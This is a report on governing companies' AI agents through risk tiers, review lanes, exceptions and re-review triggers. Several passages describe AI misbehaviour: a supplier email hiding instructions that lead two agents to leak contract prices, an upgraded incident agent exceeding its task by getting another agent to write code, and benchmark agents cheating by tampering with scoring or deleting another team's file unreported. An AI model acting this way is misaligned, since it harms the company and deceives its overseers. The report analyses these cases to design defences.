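The retailer can also base an agent's permissions on the builder's answers. If a builder says an agent won't read customer records, the platform creates it without the connector to those records. A builder who falsely answers "no" then gets an agent that can't do its job.

Permissions alone don't show what an agent is for. An agent may need the same permissions to sort supplier brochures as to rank job applicants, but only ranking applicants could be high-risk under EU law. The request form therefore has to ask about purpose directly, and a person has to check some of the answers.

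### BCG's lanes and Microsoft's colours

BCG recommends routing each request into one of four lanes based on its risk, its novelty (whether the company has seen a similar use before) and the company's readiness (whether guardrails for that use already exist).

| Lane | What belongs there | Time | Suggested share | BCG's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Common, low-risk uses | Hours | At least 75% | Summarising meetings and drafting emails for the organiser to send |
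| Trust but verify | Higher but familiar risks, with proven safeguards | Days | Up to 20% | Extending an approved customer chatbot to a new product line |
| Strategic review | High or novel risks | No figure | 5–15% | Drafting credit memos for small-business loans |
| Prohibited | Unacceptable risks | None | No figure | Changing customers' accounts or starting transactions without approval, using a new model and external data |

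The shares are a consultancy's suggestions and not measurements. BCG writes only that self-service "could conceivably" cover three-quarters of requests.

Version C closely resembles BCG's prohibited example. Version B also pays without approval, but its losses are capped, so strategic review seems to fit it better. If Version B works well, a similar agent for another of the retailer's brands could take the faster trust-but-verify lane. BCG expects the share of deep reviews to fall as a company collects safeguards that work.

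An earlier agent's approval is useful evidence only if that agent has performed well since. Otherwise the company may copy a fault that the first reviewers missed. If a new kind of agent can only write drafts, its novelty alone is a weak reason for a deep review.

Microsoft's IT department sorts its own agents into four colours. In slides from April, Microsoft (2026) lists six groups of factors used to choose the colour: data, compliance, security, identity, responsible AI and actions. The factors include whose permissions an agent uses, whether it can write as well as read, and whether IT can detect and block it. The slides give no formula for turning the factors into a colour.

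| Colour | What happens | Nearest BCG lane | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Automatic approval | Self-service | Little |
| Yellow | The agent goes live while reviewers examine it | Trust but verify | BCG's lane has a quick review, which takes days |
| Amber | The agent goes live after review and approval | Strategic review | Little |
| Red | The agent needs a high-risk exception | Prohibited | BCG mentions no exceptions |

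### Publishing while reviewing

The yellow route removes the wait for review, which can save a good deal of money. Version B would save about 11 hours of clerks' work a day, or $220 at $20 an hour, so waiting five working days for a review would cost $1,100 in lost savings. Suppose, as before, that 2% of agents have a serious defect and that review catches half of these defects. If a defect cost the full $5,000 daily limit on all five days, launching early would add an expected loss of 1% of $25,000, or $250. On these figures, the retailer should launch version B first and review it afterwards.

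But the calculation assumes that the daily limit works, which is one of the things the review is supposed to test. If the limit failed and the agent paid one $50 refund a second, the retailer would lose $180,000 in an hour. The calculation also omits harm that money can't undo, such as sending one customer's address to another.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a similar distinction for individual actions. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones go ahead while an operator stays informed, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. By the same logic, "publish while reviewing" suits an agent if someone has already tested its limits, the company can reverse its mistakes and IT can switch it off. Offering version A to a second helpdesk team would qualify, but version B would not, at least until testers had tried to get past its payment limits.

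Reviewers may also find it harder to reject an agent once 200 colleagues rely on it. And if the review never finishes, a yellow agent becomes green without anyone deciding it should. The platform could prevent this by pausing the agent when a fixed review period ends. It should warn the reviewers' manager a few days earlier, so that the team doesn't lose its agent because the reviewers are late.

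### How routing affects the workload

The workload depends mostly on how many requests go to deep review. Suppose a company receives 200 requests a month, and a uniform review takes 10 hours for each. With separate lanes, assume a self-service request takes half an hour of staff time for questions and record-keeping, a quick review takes 3 hours and a deep review takes 40.

| Routing | Self-service | Quick review | Deep review | Total hours |
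|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same review for everyone | – | – | – | 2,000 |
| 5% in deep review | 150 | 40 | 10 | 595 |
| 15% in deep review | 150 | 20 | 30 | 1,335 |
| 30% in deep review | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2,570 |

The first split into lanes, which follows BCG's shares, takes about 70% less work than uniform review. In the last row, more cautious routing moves 50 requests from self-service to deep review, which adds 39.5 hours per request and brings the total above that of uniform review. With 40 requests in quick review, the lanes stop saving time when more than 45 requests go to deep review. A company with 600 reviewer hours a month would need more than four months to clear the 2,570 hours of work that arrive in one month.

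The extra hours may be worthwhile if all 60 agents are dangerous, since a uniform review would have given each only 10 hours, but they are mostly wasted if the form is so broad that it flags harmless agents. That is a real risk with a rule like ARC's, which goes by the highest score. The company should track the share of requests sent to deep review each month. If the share rises, the company can check which answers send most requests there to learn whether the agents have become riskier or one question is flagging harmless ones.

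Some evidence on sorting requests by risk comes from medical research. In *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials*, Crosby, Malavisi and colleagues (2023) examined how long sites took to approve the practical arrangements for a trial. The median was 24 days at sites that sorted applications into low, medium and high risk, and 81 days at sites that didn't. The study could use only 150 of 3,401 trial start-ups, and because it compared existing sites, other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

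The faster approvals did not open trials sooner. The median time from first contact to an open site was 236 days with this sorting and 224 without. Ethics and governance approvals together took up only about a third of that time. A team could likewise get approval in two days and then wait six weeks for a connector. A company should measure the time from request to first use as well as the time in review.

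### Who may accept which risk

BCG advises companies to clarify decision rights but doesn't say who should hold them. Santa Fe College's *Routing Graph* assigns them to specific roles. A supervisor can approve a tool that uses only public data and has little effect on decisions. The owner of a type of data has the final say over it, including exceptions. An executive sponsor accepts risk on behalf of the whole institution, and a governance body hears requests that are novel, disputed or very risky. The college puts all agentic AI in its high tier, and autonomous action in a tier called "restricted or prohibited", so its staff have no low-risk route for agents. A company could still use the same division of responsibility.

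Companies already limit how much a manager can spend without a signature from above, and the same limits could apply to an agent's possible loss. For the retailer, that might mean:

| Decision | Who decides | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start an agent within the low-risk limits | The platform | Immediate | – |
| Approve a familiar agent with proven safeguards | One trained reviewer | 3 working days | Another reviewer takes over |
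| Launch version B | The head of customer service, once security and privacy reviewers agree | 20 working days | The reviewers' director must decide or explain |
| Launch version C | A senior executive, after the same reviews | A date agreed at the start | The agent stays off |
| Grant an exception | The executive responsible for the rule | 10 working days | The rule stands |

By default, *Agent Intake* requires approval from three of five reviewers for the riskiest agents. The other reviewers could then outvote the privacy and legal reviewers on a question of privacy law. A safer arrangement gives each reviewer a veto within their own field and lets the team appeal it.

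Silence should never count as approval for a higher-risk agent, because the most overloaded reviewers would then approve the most agents. AWS recommends automatic escalation when an approver doesn't respond in time. The review queue in Santa Fe College's *Requests Waiting for Review* gives priority to requests that are urgent, high-impact or stale. Some deadlines are outside the company's control. Microsoft's agent for answering staff questions about HR and IT could reach sensitive personal information, so it needed additional review by European works councils, which represent employees.

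### Appeals and exceptions

A reviewer who refuses a request should state which requirement the agent fails and what change would meet it. Many disputes would then end in a redesign. If the retailer's reviewers refused version C because it can change email addresses, the team could remove that action and resubmit. If the team thinks the reviewers have misjudged the risk, someone who took no part in the refusal should hear the appeal. Reviewers also need to be able to appeal when they believe the form has routed a dangerous agent to a fast lane.

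An appeal is a claim that the decision was wrong under the rules, while an exception is permission to use an agent that breaks a rule. Microsoft's slides require an exception for red agents but don't specify who grants it or how long it lasts. AI Council Toolkit's *Routing Logic*, an unsigned template, has an executive sponsor decide whether to block a prohibited use or grant an exception. No executive can waive a legal duty, so the form should separate uses that the law forbids from uses that only company policy forbids.

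*Agent Intake* describes a process that blocks an agent by default if the agent moves data across borders and the builder's country differs from the one where the data is supposed to stay. The privacy team can override the block, but the other controls still apply and the agent goes to the full set of reviewers.

Every exception should also have an end date, because the reason for it may disappear while the extra access remains. Suppose the retailer raises version B's limit from $50 to $100 for the Christmas rush. The payment system should automatically restore the old limit on 15 January. If the team wants an extension, it has to ask again and show what the agent did while it had the higher limit. A second or third renewal suggests the rule itself needs changing.

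Microsoft lets agents that belong to teams stay in use only while their owners keep confirming responsibility for them, which is close to an expiry date. It also expects newly registered agents from professional developers to meet its policies within 14 days, which works like a short, fixed-term exception.

### False answers and split projects

Anyone who fills in the form has a reason to understate the agent's risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers 70 Dutch government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems and classified most of them as minimal risk. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, warned that organisations have an incentive to choose that label because it exempts them from some requirements.

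People can give wrong answers in good faith. In slides on its findings, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) quotes an organisation that had labelled "relatively simple AI" as minimal risk before doing a proper classification, and expected to change some of the labels later. A builder who has never heard of prompt injection could also mistakenly answer that an agent reads nothing dangerous.

Reclassifying an AI use can remove reporting requirements. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traced 272 AI uses that US federal agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, 44 of them (16%) fell outside the new "high-impact" class, so the agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Most entries gave no reason or used a template sentence. The government had also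 merged two categories into one, so the figure doesn't prove that agencies were evading the rules. The paper recommends publishing a reason for every reclassification. A company could require a specific reason whenever a builder chooses the lower-risk of two plausible answers.

Treating "not sure" as a yes is cautious, but it gives an uncertain builder a reason to answer "no". Santa Fe College handles one such case better. If staff don't know how sensitive their data is, the request goes to a data steward, who can ask for more information or escalate it. A ten-minute conversation takes far less time than a needless deep review, and it gives the builder less reason to hide uncertainty.

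A second person can catch some false answers. *Agent Intake* rejects any request in which the builder and the sponsor are the same person, and repeats the check after submission so that bulk uploads can't bypass it. But the default sponsor is the builder's manager, who may want the agent as much as the builder does. Technical checks are more independent. In *Drift-detection integration*, monitoring tools compare the audience, data sources and permissions declared on the form with the agent's actual ones. If a builder declares an agent for one team and then shares it with the whole firm, the security finding is "high" severity even if the agent went through the quickest approval path. *Customer Onboarding Checklist* adds a sample review by the security team after 30 days.

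Builders can also answer every question truthfully and still avoid review by splitting a project. Suppose one agent saves summaries of customers' complaints to a shared folder, and another reads the folder and emails suppliers. The first handles personal information but sends nothing outside the company. The builder of the second describes its source as an internal folder. Together, the agents can send customers' details to anyone the second can email. Applying the higher of their two tiers to both would still miss this risk, because it comes from the connection between them.

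Public buyers split purchases for similar reasons. *Bunching Below Thresholds to Manipulate Public Procurement* (Tas, 2019) tested statistically whether EU authorities bunch estimated costs just below the limits at which stricter rules begin. Between 10% and 13% of the authorities examined had a high probability of doing this. IACRC's anti-corruption guide lists several $49,000 contracts to one company as a warning sign when the limit is $50,000.

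The retailer could look for the same pattern in its inventory. If self-service agents may read up to 100 orders a day, several agents from one team that each read 95 are worth checking. A cluster at exactly 100 may mean only that builders accepted the default. The platform should also link agents that share an owner, a folder or a connector, or that call one another, and route each linked group as one agent. Daily limits should apply to the group too, so that splitting an agent in four doesn't quadruple what it can read or spend.

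Some teams split projects because the review is bad. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that American federal contracts also cluster at the threshold for closer oversight. The added scrutiny discouraged some purchases altogether, and the contracts that received more of it performed worse. If many of the retailer's teams stay just under a limit, the company should check how long the deep review has taken and what it has caught recently before accusing anyone of cheating.

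## Moving agents between tiers as they change

An approval applies to the agent as it was when it was reviewed. Afterwards, the builder may add a connector, or a second department may start using the agent. The inventory will keep showing the old tier unless something prompts the company to review the agent again.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ARC assesses an agent at one point in time and may miss later changes, so a tier can easily go out of date. For example, they put an assistant that answers questions from internal documents in Tier 2. If it also remembers users between sessions and works with regulated data, it belongs in Tier 3, although most users would probably think of it as the same chatbot.

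Reviewing every agent on a fixed date is too slow, so a company needs a list of events that trigger a review of an agent's tier as soon as they happen. Clinton warns that a risk register reviewed quarterly can't govern systems that change faster than the company can document new risks, and advises automating the register. Models alone change more often than once a quarter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests on AI models, lists five new models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026.

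### Events that reopen a tier

| Event | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Version A's helpdesk connector gains a "send" action | Keep the action off until someone reviews it |
| New connector | The builder links version B to a courier's system | Check what the agent can now read, change and send |
| New data source | Version A starts reading customers' past complaints | Recalculate how many records a leak could expose |
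| New model | The team replaces version B's model | Repeat the tests before the switch |
| New user group | Temporary Christmas staff start using version A | Check that they can spot a bad draft |
| New neighbouring agent | Another agent starts reading version B's messages | Review the two together |
| Jump in use | The number of clerks using version A rises from 5 to 50 | Recalculate the total possible loss |
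| Incident | Version B pays the same refund twice | Reduce its authority and check similar agents |

After most of these events, the company needs to recheck only the answers that have changed. The platform can detect many of these events by comparing each agent's settings with the inventory every night.

An agent can gain a tool without its builder doing anything. OpenAI points out that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination, and advises companies to block the addition until its owner has reviewed it. Version A is in the low-risk tier largely because its connector has no "send" action, so an unnoticed update could remove the main reason for that placement. The platform can prevent this by approving named actions instead of whole connectors, so that any new action is off by default.

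A jump in use can raise the possible loss even if nobody changes a setting. Version A is allowed to open up to 100 orders per clerk per day, so going from 5 clerks to 50 raises the maximum from 500 orders a day to 5,000 without any clerk exceeding the cap. The platform should therefore also track total daily orders and review the tier again when the total has, say, doubled since the last review.

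After an incident, other agents may need attention too. OpenAI advises judging severity partly by whether other deployments may be exposed. If version B paid twice because of a fault in the payment connector, every agent that uses the connector could pay twice too.

Neither ARC nor OpenAI's checklist names a new model as a reason to reassess an agent. ARC's triggers include changes in "capabilities", which could cover a model upgrade, but a team that upgrades by changing one line of configuration may not see it that way. Something that happened at Anthropic suggests that the team should treat the upgrade as a change in capabilities.

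### Anthropic's incident-response agent

When a live service fails at 2 a.m., the engineer on call has to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and keep a record while looking for the cause. Anthropic built an agent to do much of this work. As Clinton explains, it had three tools:

- read-only access to production logs, which contained no personal information
- access to Slack, a workplace chat service, to open the channel and run the process
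- the ability to draft a Google Doc reviewing the incident afterwards

Anthropic assessed the agent with its four screening questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it read? | None. It read only Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack, so an attacker would have to be an insider or take over an account |
| What can it do? | Read widely, but write only new documents and Slack messages. It could not edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside systems |
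| What is its blast radius? | At worst, some mildly sensitive log lines in a channel with restricted access |
| Can the company see what it does? | Yes. Every action went to the security monitoring system, where anything unexpected would surface within minutes |

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and kept its tools, permissions and prompts the same. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause in a stack trace, a record of what a program was doing when it failed, before the human responder arrived. In its logged reasoning, the agent noted that it had finished its assigned work, then considered fixing the fault itself.

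The incident-response agent had no access to the code, but it could use Slack to reach another agent that could write code changes and upload them for human review. It asked the second agent for a fix, and the second agent wrote one. A person reviewed the fix before releasing it to production.

Clinton draws two lessons. First, an agent can gain new capabilities within its existing permissions, so a company should limit what the agent can access and do rather than rely on what it believes the current model can't do. Second, such limits can work even when an agent behaves unpredictably. The exchange took place in a channel where people could see it, and a person still had to review the code. By Clinton's account, the worst possible outcome was a proposed code change that contained a line from the production logs. Anthropic has since made such requests between agents a regular part of its incident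 response.

The second lesson needs a qualification, because the limit that worked was on the other agent. Permission to send Slack messages looked minor in the original assessment, but a message can prompt another agent to write code. If that agent could have released code by itself, the same message could have changed a live system without anyone's approval. The case is good evidence that a new model can change what an agent does, but weaker evidence that limits usually work, since it is one incident described by the company that makes the model.

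### Whether a new model needs a new review

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

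| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even models from the same developer can differ greatly. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so an ordinary upgrade, or a return to an older model to save money, could noticeably change an agent's behaviour. Smaller differences are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching the rate for GPT-6.2 Sol at one end and Gemini 4 Neon at the other.

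Version B could cheat in a similar way to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the team judged version B by the number of complaints it closed, it might close complaints without resolving them, and no payment limit would stop that. However, the retailer should not expect Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat on 62.8% of refunds, because the retailer's complaints may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the test scenarios.

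A model's cheating rate is also a poor measure of how much harm the cheating could do. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for attempted cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute warns the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant, because those models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

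A model that rarely cheats may still be vulnerable to attackers. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although several OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated less. Version B reads messages from strangers, so the retailer should compare models on both measures.

Changing the model should trigger a check in every tier, but the amount of work can differ. For low-risk agents, the platform team can test each model once before adding it to the approved list, and builders can then switch freely among approved models. If a company has 1,000 low-risk agents, a half-hour review of each would take 500 hours, while testing the model once might take 40.

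Before switching version B to a new model, the team should repeat its ordinary test cases and its attacks. Staff have already decided the right answers to the ordinary cases, so a program can pick out the ones where the new model decides differently. Checking 15 of these at two minutes each takes half an hour. The team should also add some recent complaints to the tests. For version C, it would also be sensible to have a clerk approve every refund again for the first few weeks on a new model.

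All of this depends on the company knowing when the model changes. If the vendor allows it, the company should pin the model to an exact version. Otherwise, it should repeat the tests on a schedule.

### Low-risk agents that are dangerous together

Suppose the retailer has a pricing agent that reads confidential supplier contracts and answers buyers' questions in an internal chat channel. A delivery agent uses the same channel to check stock. It also reads suppliers' emails and replies about delivery dates, but only to addresses on a fixed list. A reviewer could reasonably rate each agent low-risk because the pricing agent sends nothing outside the company and the delivery agent has no access to contracts.

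Then a supplier sends an email with a hidden instruction to find out what the retailer pays one of the supplier's competitors. The delivery agent posts the question in the channel, the pricing agent answers it, and the delivery agent emails the answer to the supplier, without either agent exceeding its permissions.

| | Pricing agent | Delivery agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads text that outsiders can write | No | Yes | Yes |
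| Can reach confidential data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can send data outside | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest ARC score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ARC tier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Under ARC, a group of agents takes the tier of its highest-risk member because, Liu and colleagues reason, a high-risk agent's effects can easily spread to a low-risk one. The rule works well when that is the risk, such as if version C could give instructions to a drafting agent, which would put both in Tier 3. But it fails in the case discussed here because neither agent is high-risk by itself.

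Scoring the pair as a single agent would not necessarily help. If the combined agent took the higher of the two scores on each dimension, its highest score would still be 2, the same as the highest score when the agents are assessed separately. ARC scores would reflect the danger only if an assessor saw that the connection itself raised a score, such as the one for data egress. Meta's rule identifies the danger because it depends on which properties occur together. Liu and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of multi-agent systems to future work.

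In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no member has and nobody authorised. They distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that cross organisational boundaries. The retailer can inspect and stop both of its own agents. If the supplier used an agent to write its emails, the retailer could not inspect or stop that one.

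A review of the whole system should trace data from each confidential source to everywhere it could end up. The retailer could put an invented contract price in the pricing agent's files, send the delivery agent a malicious email from a test supplier's address, and see whether the price comes back to that address.

The company can't test every combination this way, since 1,000 agents form 499,500 possible pairs. A more practical policy is to block communication between agents by default and treat each permitted connection as a new capability. Reviewers then need to examine only the agents that are linked, including those linked through a shared channel or folder. Here, the retailer could set the pricing agent to answer only people, which would break the route without limiting either agent much.

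### Promotion by evidence

Promotion gives an agent more authority and usually moves it to a higher risk tier with stricter controls. OpenAI advises security teams to determine exactly what authority an agent will gain and confirm that someone has approved it. The refund agent would need different evidence at each step.

| Step | New authority | What the retailer must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Version A to the clerk-approved version | Prepares refunds for a clerk to pay | Clerks catch errors planted in drafts, and the agent can't pay without a clerk |
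| Clerk-approved version to version B | Pays up to $50 on 5% of complaints | Its proposals match clerks' independent decisions, and its limits hold under attack |
| Version B at 5% to all complaints | Pays up to $5,000 a day | Fewer than 1% of its refunds are wrong, and enough clerks are available to take over |
| Version B to version C | Pays larger refunds and edits accounts | Its error rate on large refunds is much lower, and outside testers can't get past its limits |

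An agent's success at one step can be misleading evidence that it is ready for the next. If clerks send 95% of version A's drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent, or the clerks may have stopped reading them. The first step therefore uses planted errors, and in the second step clerks decide each refund before they see the agent's proposal.

Collecting evidence also takes time. If version B would pay about 330 refunds a day when handling all complaints, it will pay about 16 a day when handling 5% of them. At that rate, it needs nearly three weeks to reach 300 refunds, and all 300 must be error-free to rule out a 1% error rate.

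The last step is much harder to justify. If clerks catch 44% of wrong refunds, their approval saves money on refunds above about $150 when the agent's error rate is 1%, but only above about $1,500 when it is 0.1%. The retailer can therefore gradually raise the limit on what the agent pays alone as it gathers evidence of a lower error rate. But paying $4,000 refunds without a clerk would require an error rate below about 0.04%, and it would take nearly 8,000 error-free cases to show that. At 20 large refunds a day, collecting those cases from live work would take more than a year. By then the team would probably have changed the model, and the old model's record would be weak evidence of the new one's error rate.

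Past complaints could supply cases faster, but they would not show how fraudsters would respond to an agent that pays $4,000 on its own. Based on these figures, the retailer should raise version B's limit in steps and still have clerks approve large refunds, and it may never need the full version C.

### Demotion

Demotion should be much quicker than promotion because it takes authority away. The manager on duty should be able to return version B to clerk approval at once, without a meeting. Only the people who approved version B should be able to restore its authority, and only after the team has found the cause of the problem and repeated the relevant tests.

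The retailer can also set a threshold for automatic demotion. Suppose staff check 100 randomly chosen refunds each week, which takes a little over three hours, and demote version B if at least four are wrong. If version B's true error rate is 1%, it will reach this threshold by chance in about 1.8% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, the check has about a 74% chance of detecting the increase in the first week and a 93% chance within two.

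Hitting the $5,000 daily limit should trigger demotion immediately, because a sudden fraud could cost more before the next weekly check than a false alarm would. A two-day demotion over a false alarm would cost about $440 in clerks' time.

A team may also want to demote its own agent to avoid heavier controls. If the retailer decides that version B isn't worth the extra work, it can remove the "send" and "pay" actions and use the agent as version A. The change shouldn't need another full review, but the platform should confirm that the agent's old credentials no longer work.

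### Retiring agents without an owner

An agent can outlast the job it was built for or the person who built it. In slides from April 2026, Microsoft describes its IT department's rules for keeping and deleting agents. Every agent must have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and IT deletes agents that have no owner or break its policies. More detailed rules vary with the type of agent.

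| Type of agent | Does IT enforce ownership? | What the agent's survival depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with no files or actions | No, because a takeover is low-risk | IT deletes it if it has no owner |
| Simple agent with embedded files | Yes, with a second owner when the builder shares it | IT deletes it if it has no owner |
| Agent on a SharePoint document site | Yes | The site meets IT's policies and its owners keep confirming it |
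| Agent belonging to a Microsoft 365 group | Yes | The group still exists |
| Copilot Studio agent in a personal environment | Yes | IT deletes the environment when the owner leaves |
| Copilot Studio agent in a custom environment | Yes | The environment meets IT's policies and its owners keep confirming it |

The slides mark the method for the simplest agents as "TBD" and present a rules engine for managing ownerless agents as future work.

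Microsoft also retires personal environments when they fall out of use. This works for a personal drafting agent, because deleting one that nobody has opened for three months does little harm. But Version B would go on paying refunds every day even if nobody was responsible for it, so a check for inactivity would never flag it. Its owner should have to confirm it regularly, and the confirmation request could show last month's refunds and errors for the owner to check.

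When version B's owner leaves, the retailer could make the owner's manager responsible for it for 14 days, since deleting it immediately would leave customers waiting. Microsoft's slides include a workflow that, for some agents, notifies managers and co-sponsors when an owner is leaving the company. If nobody has taken over the agent after 14 days, the platform should return it to clerk approval, and retire it if it still has no owner a month later.

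When the retailer retires the agent, it should remove the agent's credentials and connections to other agents. It should keep the payment logs, because a customer may dispute a refund months later.

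## Introducing the scheme in a company

By the time a company introduces risk tiers, its staff are usually using agents already, including some it doesn't know about. A sensible order of work is:

1. Find the agents already in use, and immediately restrict the few that could do serious harm.
2. Build the low-risk tier, so that staff have somewhere to move their agents.
3. Start with a few common, harmless uses.
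4. Name an owner for each agent and each shared connector.
5. Block unapproved tools, then extend the scheme to more departments and riskier agents.

Microsoft gives similar advice based on its IT department's experience. It suggests first providing a safe space for simple agents, then giving a few trusted builders more powerful tools and watching them closely. The second step shows where the existing reviews have gaps. This is one company's judgement, and Microsoft didn't compare this sequence with others.

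### Four companies' accounts

Microsoft is the largest of these companies, and its IT department had more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents in April 2026, according to Microsoft's slides. Clinton explains that compliance staff at Anthropic who aren't engineers built their own agents. InterWorks, a technology consultancy, describes how its staff build applications with AI. Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, gave its employees an agent called Goose. Jones (2025) describes Goose's design in *MCP in the Enterprise*, and Chain of Thought's *How Block Deployed AI Agents to 12,000 Employees in 8 Weeks* gives the scale of the deployment.

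| Company | Scale | Design | People responsible | Admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 200,000 employees | More powerful building tools bring more review | AI administrators, with identity and security teams | "Partial blind spots" in monitoring |
| Anthropic | No count of staff-built agents | An internal platform where security can see what staff build | Staff build, and people with the authority to accept risk do so | In July 2026, Anthropic's formal audit logs didn't include Cowork activity |
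| InterWorks | No count of apps | Four tiers, based on who uses the app | The builder and an independent developer | A corrupted AI reviewer could let malicious code through |
| Block | 12,000 employees in eight weeks | A pre-installed agent with approved connectors | Block's engineers write the connectors | In 2025, human approval for riskier operations still needed work |

These are the companies' own accounts, and Microsoft, Anthropic and InterWorks sell related products or advice. The accounts show how a company can organise the work, but not how much harm that work prevented.

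### Finding the agents already in use

Microsoft's registry automatically collects each agent's owner, intended users and place of creation from the platforms it supports. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that administrators use the registry to find ownerless, unused and duplicate agents, as well as agents whose use is growing quickly. In March, Microsoft (2026) said its new tools gave it visibility it had lacked a year earlier. But such a registry is unlikely to show a chatbot that an employee uses through a personal account.

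The retailer could start with simpler evidence. Sign-in records show which outside tools staff have connected to their work accounts, and expense claims show who is paying for AI subscriptions. It should also ask staff which AI tools they use, and promise not to punish anyone for a tool they declare.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents both have missed. Suppose the sign-in records reveal 40 agents and the staff survey reveals 30, with 20 appearing in both. The survey found half of the agents in the sign-in records. If it also found half of all agents, the total is

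40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The retailer has found 50 of them (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because someone who hides an agent from the survey may also keep it off their work account.

A large company can't examine every app and agent it finds. Looking at 500,000 of them for one minute each would take more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of one person's work. Microsoft uses permissions, connectors and usage patterns to decide which agents need attention first.

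### Whether to start with the most dangerous agents

There is a good argument for dealing with dangerous agents before building anything for harmless ones. The table divides the retailer's 50 known agents into three groups and uses the illustrative losses and 2% defect rate from earlier.

| What the agents can do | Number | Possible loss per agent | Total expected loss | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
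| Draft or summarise | 40 | $5,000 | $4,000 | Leave running until the platform is ready |
| Search customer records | 8 | $150,000 | $24,000 | Restrict to the records each task needs |
| Send messages or make payments | 2 | $2,000,000 | $80,000 | Remove those actions immediately |

The two most dangerous agents account for about 74% of the expected loss. Clinton gives another reason to worry about them, warning that a company's first serious agent incident will set back its whole AI programme. After a $2 million loss, executives might well shut down the drafting tools too.

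However, if the retailer built the complete high-risk process first, the platform team would start with its hardest project. The builders of the 40 harmless agents would have no supported platform for months and would keep using their own tools.

The retailer can avoid most of this conflict because restricting a dangerous agent is much quicker than approving one. It might take an afternoon to remove an agent's "pay" action and have clerks make the payments. The retailer can then build the low-risk tier and reconsider automatic payments later.

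Clinton suggests starting with the agent that staff are pressing for hardest and working out the company's conditions for approving it. If that agent is version B, the retailer can tell the team early that it will need its own identity and a payment cap. The team can work on both while the low-risk tier opens.

### Offering a supported tool before a ban

Block's experience shows why companies should provide a usable alternative before they ban a tool. Goose began as a tool for engineers, but staff in marketing, finance and customer service soon wanted it to work with their everyday systems. A Block speaker quoted by Aviator said the security team was alarmed when employees began installing unvetted connectors. Block's engineers wrote their own connectors, and the company bundled more than 100 of them with Goose, according to All Things Open. With those available, staff lose much less if the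 company bans outside connectors.

A speaker in a talk published by the SANS Institute calls the opposite policy the "Framework of No". Under it, the speaker argues, employees stop asking the security team because they expect a refusal, and move to personal accounts on devices the company doesn't manage. When something goes wrong, the company doesn't know which AI systems were involved. This is an argument, not a measured result, but Clinton also blames most shadow adoption on slow approval, and Netflix likewise provided supported tools before enforcing their use.

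A company that bans tools should also tell staff what they may do. A Zapier executive argues in TechRadar's *Most enterprise AI governance is already out of date* that a list of prohibitions leaves people to guess about everything else. The retailer could tell its clerks that they may use version A for any complaint, and that company computers will block other chatbots from 1 March. Builders would have until then to move their agents. If the retailer discovers a tool that is already sending customer records to an unknown supplier, it should block that tool immediately.

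### Choosing the first uses and their owners

Anthropic's compliance agents are good examples of first uses. They help answer security questionnaires, read suppliers' notices about new subcontractors, and flag the subcontractors Anthropic should object to. The work is frequent and mostly reading and writing, and a person can act on the result. The analysts built the agents themselves with Anthropic's coding agent. Clinton argues that an analyst who builds a tool where the company can see it has no need for shadow AI.

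InterWorks uses tiers to decide how much review an application needs:

| Tier | Who uses the application | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only its builder | Almost no oversight |
| 2 | InterWorks staff | AI review, overseen by an independent developer |
| 3 | Clients | A person reviews the code, more closely if the data is sensitive |
| 4 | The public, or several clients sharing one application | As in tier 3, with checks that one client can't see another's data |

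Most of the applications InterWorks expects staff to build belong in tier 2. People who aren't developers have turned an idea into a basic working application in less than a day. Unexpectedly, the AI reviewers kept reporting smaller faults after they had found the serious ones, until their suggested fixes would have broken working features. InterWorks now tells the reviewers in later rounds to check only the previous fixes and any critical faults that earlier rounds missed.

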